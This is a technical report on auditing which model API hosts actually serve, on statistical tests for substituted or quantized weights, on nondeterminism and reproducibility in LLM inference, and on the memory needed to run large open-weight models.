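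Settings can get lost on the way to the model, and their defaults can differ between hosts. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning setting didn't arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Parikh sent identical requests to 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%.

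Results on agentic tests also depend on how the host handles tool calls. A model calls a tool by writing text in a fixed format, which the host's software has to recognize and convert into a structured request. If the conversion fails, the model appears unable to use tools. The choice of programming interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one.

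### How Model Equality Testing works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to compare a host with a reference copy of the model using only the text they generate. The auditor sends the same prompts to both several times, with the same settings, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Gao and colleagues call this a Hamming kernel, k. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions:

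MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(h, h′)] − 2 × E[k(r, h)],

where r and r′ are two answers from the reference, h and h′ are two answers from the host, and E is the average over many pairs.

Suppose each word is one token, and the reference answers a prompt with "red apples fall" half the time and "ripe pears fall" the other half, while the host always answers "red apples fall". Two reference answers share 3 words half the time and 1 word otherwise, an average of 2. Two host answers always share 3. A reference answer and a host answer share 2 on average, so the MMD is 2 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 1. If the host gave both answers equally often, the MMD would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.

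The kernel compares answers position by position, so it can miss some differences between a host and the reference. If the reference gives "red apples" and "ripe pears" equally often, and the host gives "red pears" and "ripe apples" equally often, the MMD is zero although the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this because the kernel needs fewer samples than more complete kernels to detect the changes hosts are likely to make.

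Two batches from the same copy also differ by chance. To measure this, the auditor can repeatedly draw both batches from the reference, or shuffle the answers as in logprob tracking. In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-made). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

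For real hosts, Gao and colleagues used two references, one at 32 bits and one at 16, since both are commonly accepted. They rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both:

reject if p₁ < 0.01 and p₂ < 0.01.

An honest host matches at least one of the two references and has at most a 1% chance of failing that comparison, so its chance of failing both is also at most 1%. However, requiring an endpoint to fail both comparisons makes the test miss more altered endpoints. To reduce the influence of chance, Gao and colleagues ran each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if it failed at least half of the runs.

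### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024 the test covered nine hosts of four of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters each. All the models continued snippets of Wikipedia text, and the smaller ones also wrote code and followed instructions. An endpoint counts as flagged here if it failed the test on any of these tasks.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
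| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, DeepInfra, Together (each) | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's. When asked to continue a partial book title, its Llama-3 8B gave the same publisher and year, "St. Martin's Press, 1988", in all three published samples, while the reference gave different details each time. A lower sampling temperature than the user requested could explain this, but the study doesn't identify the cause. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the reference was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

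A flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily score worse. On the coding task, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Passing is also limited evidence. Together passed on all four models although it had disclosed that it used quantization. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, which the paper declares.)

### Which checks a host can evade

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well an auditor could detect a host that was secretly cutting costs. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy was only 48% to 52%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy, so the method can detect the substitution of a very different model but not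 quantization.

Asking a model to identify itself has similar limits. Models usually gave their family and developer correctly but rarely their size or precision, and a hidden system prompt saying they were Llama usually made the check give the wrong result.

Benchmark scores changed very little under 8-bit quantization, so they may not reveal that a host is using it. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The evaluator's published score would then be correct for the weights but wrong for the service other customers received.

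Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original simulations. On smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when a host sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized copy, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest host.

Model Equality Testing can also flag hosts that serve the correct weights. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing their weights, the test reported a different model 67% of the time. They propose checking which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as one of three email services. This reduced false positives to 7%. For someone trying to repeat a score, though, a hidden prompt is worth detecting even if the weights are correct.

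Cai and colleagues considered logprobs the strongest software check when a host returns them. The hardware alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can prove which program and weights it loaded. Using one reduced throughput by less than 3% on a single graphics processor with 64 simultaneous requests. Both methods work only if the host agrees to provide them.

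An auditor with a reference copy can get more from ordinary text than these results suggest. At temperature zero, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between hosts and their own copies on 100 prompts. One small numerical difference can change a token, and everything after it may then diverge. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this by feeding the host's answer into the reference copy. At each position, the copy reads the host's own preceding text and calculates how far the host's next token falls short of the copy's first choice:

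gap = (highest score among all tokens) − (score of the host's token).

These scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. If the copy gives its highest-scoring token 12.0 and the host's token 11.9, the gap of 0.1 is probably numerical noise, but repeated gaps of 3 or 4 are not. At higher temperatures, the copy and the host need the same random seed so that the copy can reproduce the random part of each choice. More than 98% of tokens then match on an honest host, and the method distinguishes a 4-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was less reliable at detecting a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one model, because unaltered copies on different chips also varied.

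### How much scores differ

Epoch AI compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond, with four runs per host. Scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch AI concluded that the host was the largest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. Some of the difference is due to chance, since two hosts that both serve a model correctly can differ by about 4 points at 75% accuracy with 792 answers each. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so evaluators who test a model in its first weeks run the greatest risk of measuring a host's bugs.

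The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times on each host of gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, identified this as the test on which scores varied most among hosts. Each score is based on 960 answers (30 problems, 32 runs), so chance can explain gaps of only a few points.

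Moonshot has published the most detailed figures for individual hosts. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent 4,000 requests to each host and checked whether the model called a tool when Moonshot's own service did, and whether the call had the required format. These are the shares of correctly formatted calls on 15 November 2025:

| Host or engine | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
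| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |

A host that serves one model well may serve another badly, even when both come from the same developer. On K2 0905, AtlasCloud and Together scored close to the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang. The two hosts' errors may therefore come from widely used software rather than from quantization. An evaluator who ran the weights on their own hardware with the same software could have got the same errors. Moonshot's own service repairs badly formatted tool identifiers before they reach the model, so part of its 100% score comes from code outside the weights.

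Every tool call that Groq returned for K2 0905 was validly formatted, but its decisions about when to call a tool scored 69.5% for similarity to Moonshot's, below the 80% Moonshot considers acceptable. Nebius made 644 calls, compared with Moonshot's 1,274.

The similarity score has a narrow useful range. For K2 Thinking, repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged only 76%, and Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. Moonshot's service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a host that called a tool on every request would score about 66%. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, but it has published the script and half of the test set, so others can check its results.

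In April 2026, Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks alongside Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from Moonshot, attributes a significant share of the anomalous scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings. It also reports widespread differences between hosts that the settings didn't explain. The new checks include problems with long mathematical answers, because short benchmarks can miss damage from quantization or memory faults.

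### Gemma under the name of Llama

Parikh's audit in October 2026 is the broadest recent check of what hosts serve. He asked models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", and compared the replies with profiles of 94 models. With forty answers, this method identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. He asked each question four times at 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models, for $7.20 in total.

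The answers matched the advertised model on 92 endpoints. Of the other four, one probably served Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The fourth advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but almost certainly served Google's Gemma 4. Its one-word answers resembled Gemma's, and two of its answers gave the model's name as Gemma 4. It also charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, as Gemma's hosts did, while Maverick's other hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21 on the same messages.

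The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and within a week the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter's list. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter had sent four of ten Maverick requests that didn't specify a host to an endpoint with Gemma's token counts. A benchmark run that way could have mixed answers from two companies' models in one score.

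Outright substitution was rare, but 22 of the 96 endpoints, including the four mismatches, gave answers that differed detectably from those of other hosts of the same model. One-word answers can't show how much these differences would affect benchmark scores.

### Building a trusted copy

When the weights are public, an evaluator can settle many of these doubts by running a reference copy and comparing the host's answers with it. The copy needs to run only long enough to produce the reference answers. If the host's answers match, the evaluator can use the host for the large and expensive tests.

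Auditors outside the company have no independent copy of a proprietary model to compare with the official endpoint, so they can't detect faults in that endpoint this way. They can still compare a reseller with it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's.

Querying the host is cheap. In Gao and colleagues' study, no test cost more than $0.93, even at the most expensive endpoint. Generating the reference answers takes little computing time, since 250 answers of 50 tokens total 12,500 tokens, but it requires enough memory to load the model. One graphics processor is enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while Gao and colleagues noted that most users could use the 405-billion-parameter version only through a host. Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors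 each, or 240 processor-hours. A group with the hardware can save others from generating reference answers by publishing its own, as Gao and colleagues did with a million completions from five models.

The copy also has to be set up correctly. If it uses an outdated chat template, an honest host will fail the test. If the copy's scores match those the developer published, that is some evidence that it is set up correctly, but a disagreement between the copy and the host doesn't show which one is wrong.

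Evaluators who can't run their own copy of a model can use the developer's endpoint as the reference. Epoch AI warns that developers' endpoints often have weaker data protection than other hosts, which is a problem for private test questions, but the comparison can use public ones. The developer's endpoint may also be unreliable. In one of Parikh's two unexplained cases, Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closer to those of a later Mistral model in two of three runs.

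When the developer offers no endpoint, *Token Arena* (2026) uses the best full-precision host it can find and labels the result second-tier. Parikh's comparison with other hosts needs no reference, but it assumes that most of them are right. That assumption would have been doubtful for Kimi K2 0905. Six of the 14 outside hosts and engines Moonshot tested produced correctly formatted calls only 72% to 76% of the time, and without Moonshot's own results an auditor could have taken their error rate as normal for the model.

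## Experiments on repeating a run with fixed weights

An evaluator who checks a host against a downloaded copy of a model needs to know how stable the copy's own answers are. With default settings, the copy may give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though its weights haven't changed. Rounding causes this variation. Researchers now understand the cause well enough to remove most or all of the variation, but doing so makes the model slower.

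### Why the order of addition matters

To choose each token, a model multiplies and adds billions of numbers. The computer stores each one with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format that many evaluators use, has only seven binary digits after the leading one. The next number it can store after 1 is 1 + 1/128, or about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

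(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1

In the second line, the computer rounds 1.0016 down to 1 before adding 0.0027. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result in this example.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that a common explanation for varying answers is usually wrong. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts on many cores at once and then combines the results. According to the explanation, answers varied because the order in which the results were combined depended on which core finished first. But when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. The result for a single row of numbers did change when the processor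 calculated it together with 2,047 other rows instead of alone.

Servers process requests in batches, and the software may choose different kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) for different batch sizes. These kernels split the sums differently. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. On the evaluator's own machine, it can depend on when each request starts and finishes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the number of other requests in a batch could change an answer's probabilities, but the wording of those requests never did.

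A rounding difference usually has no visible effect because one token is clearly the most probable, but it can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the second. At temperature zero, the model therefore chose a different word in each run. It then continued from different text, which could lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

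How often this happens depends on how common near-ties are. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the logprobs of the two most probable tokens at 2.6 million positions. For small values of x, the share of positions with a gap below x was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. In BF16, moving to another type of processor typically changed the gap by 0.063. Only half of such changes go in the direction that can flip the choice, so with ρ = 0.1 the chance of a flip at any one token is roughly

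p = ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003.

If each token has a chance p of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is about 96% for 1,000 tokens. In FP32, the typical change was about 0.00002, and the same calculation gives about 0.1%. A fuller estimate, which uses the whole range of measured changes, typically came within a factor of about 1.5 of the divergence Cooper and colleagues observed. Because the chance of at least one flip grows with length, long answers, such as those of reasoning models, are hard to repeat word for word.

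### One thousand answers to the same prompt

Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader would probably have accepted either, but the answers diverged further after that, resulting in 80 different texts.

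The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment used only one prompt, but it is good evidence that batch size caused the variation in that setup, since changing only the kernels removed it. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary inference engine, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds (about 62% longer than normal) with an improved version.

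### Changing the processor, the number of processors and the batch size

Someone who repeats a published test will often have different hardware from the original testers. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by running four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, covering every combination of two types of Nvidia processor (L40S and A100), two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows how much scores varied across the 12 setups for a reasoning model and an ordinary one. FP16 is a 16-bit number format with three more bits of precision than BF16.

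| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

*Standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points.*

The 9.15-point variation is large partly because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. By the usual standard-error formula, a score based on 30 independent draws has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. Rounding therefore made the reasoning model's score vary about as much as drawing a new random answer to every problem. Temperature zero did almost nothing to stabilize this score, although many researchers report a single run at that setting.

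In BF16, the same model's text diverged on more than 90% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The BF16 score still varied by only about one point, evidently because most of the changed texts either received the same grade or offset one another in the score.

Answer lengths were even less stable. On AIME, the standard deviation in the length of the reasoning model's answer to a given problem averaged 9,190 tokens in BF16, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B. A single BF16 run could easily make a method for shortening models' reasoning look effective when only the hardware had changed.

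FP32 greatly reduces these issues, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and twice the running time of BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged with it.

Cooper and colleagues extended the comparison to three generations of Nvidia processors (A100, L40S and H100), with three small models and four benchmarks. In BF16, the generated text differed between at least one pair of processors on 31% to 100% of problems. With LayerCast, the share was at most 0.51%. Their method, ReproFuse, also calculates in FP32 but fixes the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. With ReproFuse, the text differed on only one problem across the twelve combinations of model and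 benchmark, and the final answer to that problem was the same. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues note that models above 70 billion might behave differently.

### Hosted models at temperature zero

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 points. The table shows how often a model gave the same answer, or exactly the same text, in all ten runs. College math was one of the least stable tasks, and navigation, where the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the start, was one of the most stable.

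| Hosted model | College math: same answer | College math: same text | Navigation: same answer | Navigation: same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 76% | 96.4% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0% | 99.6% | 46% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25% | 0% | 98.4% | 64% |
| Llama-3 8B | 22% | 0% | 96.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7% | 0% | 84.8% | 50% |

A single run can reveal little about a model's performance. Across repeated runs, Mixtral answered 75 of the 100 college math questions correctly at least once, but only three correctly every time.

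The open-weight models in the table were no more repeatable than the proprietary ones, because they too ran on other companies' servers. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, its output was the same every time. They suspected that optimizations such as batching caused the variation on the hosted endpoints, but they couldn't check.

Downloading the weights eliminates changes to the model as a source of variation and lets the evaluator study the others. Yuan and colleagues could vary the number of processors while keeping everything else the same, which an outsider can't do with GPT-4o.

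### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

The two main open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes based on the same idea, both off by default. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a server that answers incoming requests can give repeatable results only in this mode. For a fixed list of prompts, the user can instead turn off multiprocessing, which makes vLLM schedule the requests the same way each time. The vLLM project previously told users that results from a running server couldn't be made reproducible.

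As of November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the mode as a beta feature. The mode had at first required Nvidia's H100 generation or later, but it now also worked on the older A100 and on some AMD and Intel processors. The tested models included DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, so the mode was no longer limited to small models.

SGLang introduced its deterministic mode in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which Qwen3-8B answered the same prompts 50 times in different batches. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced the same output for a given prompt. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with two of the three attention backends (the programs that calculate how tokens affect one another).

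The first version of SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. By December 2026, SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* included a configuration for one such model. It also covered temperatures above zero, where the same seed gives the same sample each time. With the FlashInfer backend, the mode still can't reuse computation on text that several prompts share. This affects benchmarks in particular, because they often repeat the same instructions at the start of every question.

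Neither mode ensures identical results on different chips. vLLM guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and with the same version of vLLM. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another method for making outputs independent of the batch, treats each type of processor as a separate deployment and doesn't guarantee matching results across them. A reader with an H100 therefore can't expect to reproduce text from an A100 exactly, even if both use the deterministic mode. ReproFuse comes closer to matching results across chips, but it doesn't control the attention calculation. Its logprob gaps matched exactly at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% when one of the processors was an H100. The remaining differences were so small that they almost never changed the text.

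The modes can also fail. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang reported in *Batch-invariance* that none of the small models they tried with vLLM's initial code was batch-invariant on their machines. They had not tested the model for which the developers had claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the programmer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 processors with the mode switched on but passed on other hardware. Before relying on either mode, it is worth spending a few minutes sending the same prompts in batches of several sizes and checking that the outputs match.

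### Conditions for an exact repeat

Special modes aren't strictly necessary if the evaluator can reproduce the original batches. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library and got bit-for-bit identical results when the conditions were the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies also produced matching results, so the second run needs the same type of chip but not the same physical one.

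The exceptions were certain kernels for models with 4-bit or 8-bit integer weights. These kernels add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. One quantized version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one kernel and stable results with another, so recording only that a model was "4-bit" isn't enough to reproduce a run.

An exact repeat requires all of the following to match:

| What must match | What to record | Why it matters |
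|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes | Copies under one name can differ |
| Prompt | The exact tokens the model received | Templates can insert text such as the date |
| Software | Versions of the engine, PyTorch, Nvidia's CUDA and the attention backend | Updates can bring different kernels |
| Precision | Number format, quantization method and kernel | These had the largest effect in Cankaya's tests |
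| Chip | Exact processor model | Chip generations do the arithmetic differently |
| Number of chips | How the engine divided the model among them | Dividing a layer changes the order of addition |
| Batch handling | Batch-invariant mode, or the batch size at every step | Batch size can change the order of addition |
| Sampling | Temperature, other settings and the seed | The seed determines the draws above temperature zero |

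The standard chat template for Llama 3.2 puts the date in the system prompt, so a test that runs past midnight uses two different prompts, which is easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that the change of date could make up to 37.6% of problems appear to diverge between processors when there was otherwise no divergence.

Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a software update will change a model's results. On the A100, Cankaya got identical results with CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Keeping the whole software environment in a container, a package that another machine can run unchanged, is safer than guessing which updates matter.

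Another risk is autotuning, in which software tries several kernels and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the same processor, it chose a different configuration for one of nine matrix shapes, because two candidates were almost equally fast. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable training runs, tells users to turn autotuning off.

The number of chips affects the results only if the engine splits individual layers among them. If each chip handles whole layers and passes the result on, the sums stay the same. Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four A100s used this way.

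The original type of chip may eventually become hard to find. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia processors, including their rounding, on an ordinary CPU. It exactly reproduced the intermediate values in Qwen3-4B's building blocks. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. It would be very slow on a large benchmark, but it could be used to check a few disputed answers.

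### When repeated sampling is enough

Most evaluators want to know how accurate a model is, and making a run exactly repeatable doesn't improve that estimate. If each of Yuan and colleagues' 12 BF16 setups had been fully deterministic, each would have given the same AIME score every time, but the scores would still have varied between setups, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A single deterministic score can be too high or too low by chance, and repeating the run exactly reproduces the same error.

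For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to each question above temperature zero and reporting the average accuracy, average length and error bars. They suggest a single FP32 run at temperature zero only for people who can't run several samples. When they averaged 16 sampled runs of the DeepSeek model on AIME in BF16, the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so the extra precision no longer had any visible benefit.

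Averaging also works for hosted models that no longer let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements, and about 96% of its test cases were valid in each run. The test cases could differ between runs, but the conclusion about GPT-5's performance stayed the same.

Error bars can also show that a conclusion isn't firm. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* repeatedly resampled its prompts and re-ranked its eight models each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the new rankings, while the first-placed model stayed first in only 68%. The study could therefore identify the worst model reliably, but not the best. Making every answer repeatable would not have changed this, because the uncertainty came from having so few prompts.

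Exact repetition is worth the effort when a particular answer matters more than the average. An engineer looking for a bug needs to trigger it again, and an auditor may need to confirm that a given model produced a given text. Exact repetition also helps researchers study rare failures. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 new samples have only about a 10% chance of containing another example. A second team with the same weights, seed, batch handling and type of chip could reproduce the original answer in one attempt and study how the model arrived at it.

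## How memory and cost limit which open-weight models can be tested

An evaluator can control the weights, software and batches only if the model fits in the available memory. They can estimate whether it fits from a few numbers in the model's configuration file.

### The memory calculation

During a run, the graphics processor's memory has to hold the weights, a cache that grows with the length of the text, and various working buffers:

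memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + key-value cache + overhead.

A parameter takes up 2 bytes at 16-bit precision, 1 byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140, 70 and 35 GB, according to Novita AI's *How Much RAM Memory Does Llama 3.1 70B Use?*

The key-value cache saves the model from repeating work. In each layer, the model compares the newest token with the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its key and its value. The engine calculates these once and keeps them. Each layer has several key-value heads, which store separate keys and values, so the cache takes up

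2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, according to ApXML's *Llama 3.1 8B*, and its head size is 128. At 16 bits, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, to the key-value cache. The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes per number stored. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* warns that some references leave out one of these 2s and get half the correct size. A text of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, needs 16 GiB, or about 17 GB.

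| Model | Weights | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens | Total before overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 bits | 16 GB | 128 KiB | 17 GB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16 bits | 140 GB | 320 KiB | 43 GB | 183 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B), 8-bit weights | 671 GB | 69 KiB | 9 GB | 680 GB |

At its full context length, the 8B model needs slightly more memory than a 32 GB consumer card has, but with 32,768 tokens of text it needs about 20 GB and fits on a 24 GB card. The 70B model needs at least three 80 GB cards, and in practice four, because its 8 key-value heads don't divide evenly among three. DeepSeek V3's weights alone exceed the 640 GB of a server with eight 80 GB cards. A server with eight 141 GB cards has 1,128 GB, which leaves about 450 GB after the weights are loaded.

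DeepSeek V3 has a smaller cache per token than the 8B Llama because it stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes cache calculations for many models, calculates the size per token as 61 layers × (512 + 64) numbers × 2 bytes. The formula also overestimates the cache for Google's Gemma 4 31B, in which 50 of the 60 layers look back only a limited distance and can discard older entries. Counting every layer in full gives 106 GiB at 131,072 tokens, but the 10 layers that keep the whole text take up only about 6 GiB, and the others add a fixed amount.

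The cache also grows with the number of questions the model answers at once. An evaluator who runs Llama 3.1 8B on 32 questions at once, with 32,768 tokens each, needs 128 GiB of cache, more than eight times the size of the weights. Running one question at a time keeps the cache smaller but wastes most of the processor's speed.

Memory overhead is the hardest part to predict. In the forum thread *Llama 3.1 8b Instruct*, a user expected the 8B model to need 32 GB at its full context length but ran out of memory on an 80 GB card at about 60,000 tokens. One possible cause is that some software calculates a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the prompt, although it needs only the scores at the last position. With 60,000 positions, about 128,000 vocabulary tokens and 4 bytes per score, these scores take about 31 GB.

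vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, adds 20% to the size of the weights as a rule of thumb. It also describes a case where this would not have been enough. On two AMD cards with 192 GB each, the weights took up about 145 GiB per card, which seemed to leave more than 30 GiB. The engine refused to start because it was 13.5 GiB short of having any room for the cache.

### Why unused experts still need memory

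Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 per token. The model uses only 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, for each token.

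The other experts have to stay in memory because the next token will probably need different ones. If the router picked experts evenly and at random, the chance that a token would not use a particular expert would be 1 − 16/896, or 98.2%, and the chance that 256 tokens in a row would not use it would be 0.982²⁵⁶, or about 1%. A few paragraphs of text would therefore use about 99% of the experts in each layer. Real routers pick some experts more often than others, so reaching that share takes more text, but a server answering dozens of questions at once still uses a large share of the experts at every step.

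Using only some of a model's parameters for each token reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, but all 180 billion of its parameters must be kept in memory.

### Which models fit on which machines

According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, the highest-scoring open-weight models above 150 billion parameters in November 2026 were Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training before the release had raised the model's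 coding and cyber defense scores, so earlier scores don't apply to the published weights.

The table below gives the memory each model needs, including vLLM's 20% margin, and the smallest machine with that much memory. The consumer card is an RTX 5090 with 32 GB, and the workstation has one RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB. The servers have eight cards each, totaling 640 GB (H100), 1,128 GB (H200) or about 2,300 GB (B300).

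| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 19 GB, consumer card | 10 GB, consumer card | 5 GB, consumer card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74 GB, workstation | 37 GB, workstation | 19 GB, consumer card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | – | – | 72 GB, workstation |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 432 GB, H100 server | 216 GB, H100 server | 108 GB, H100 server |
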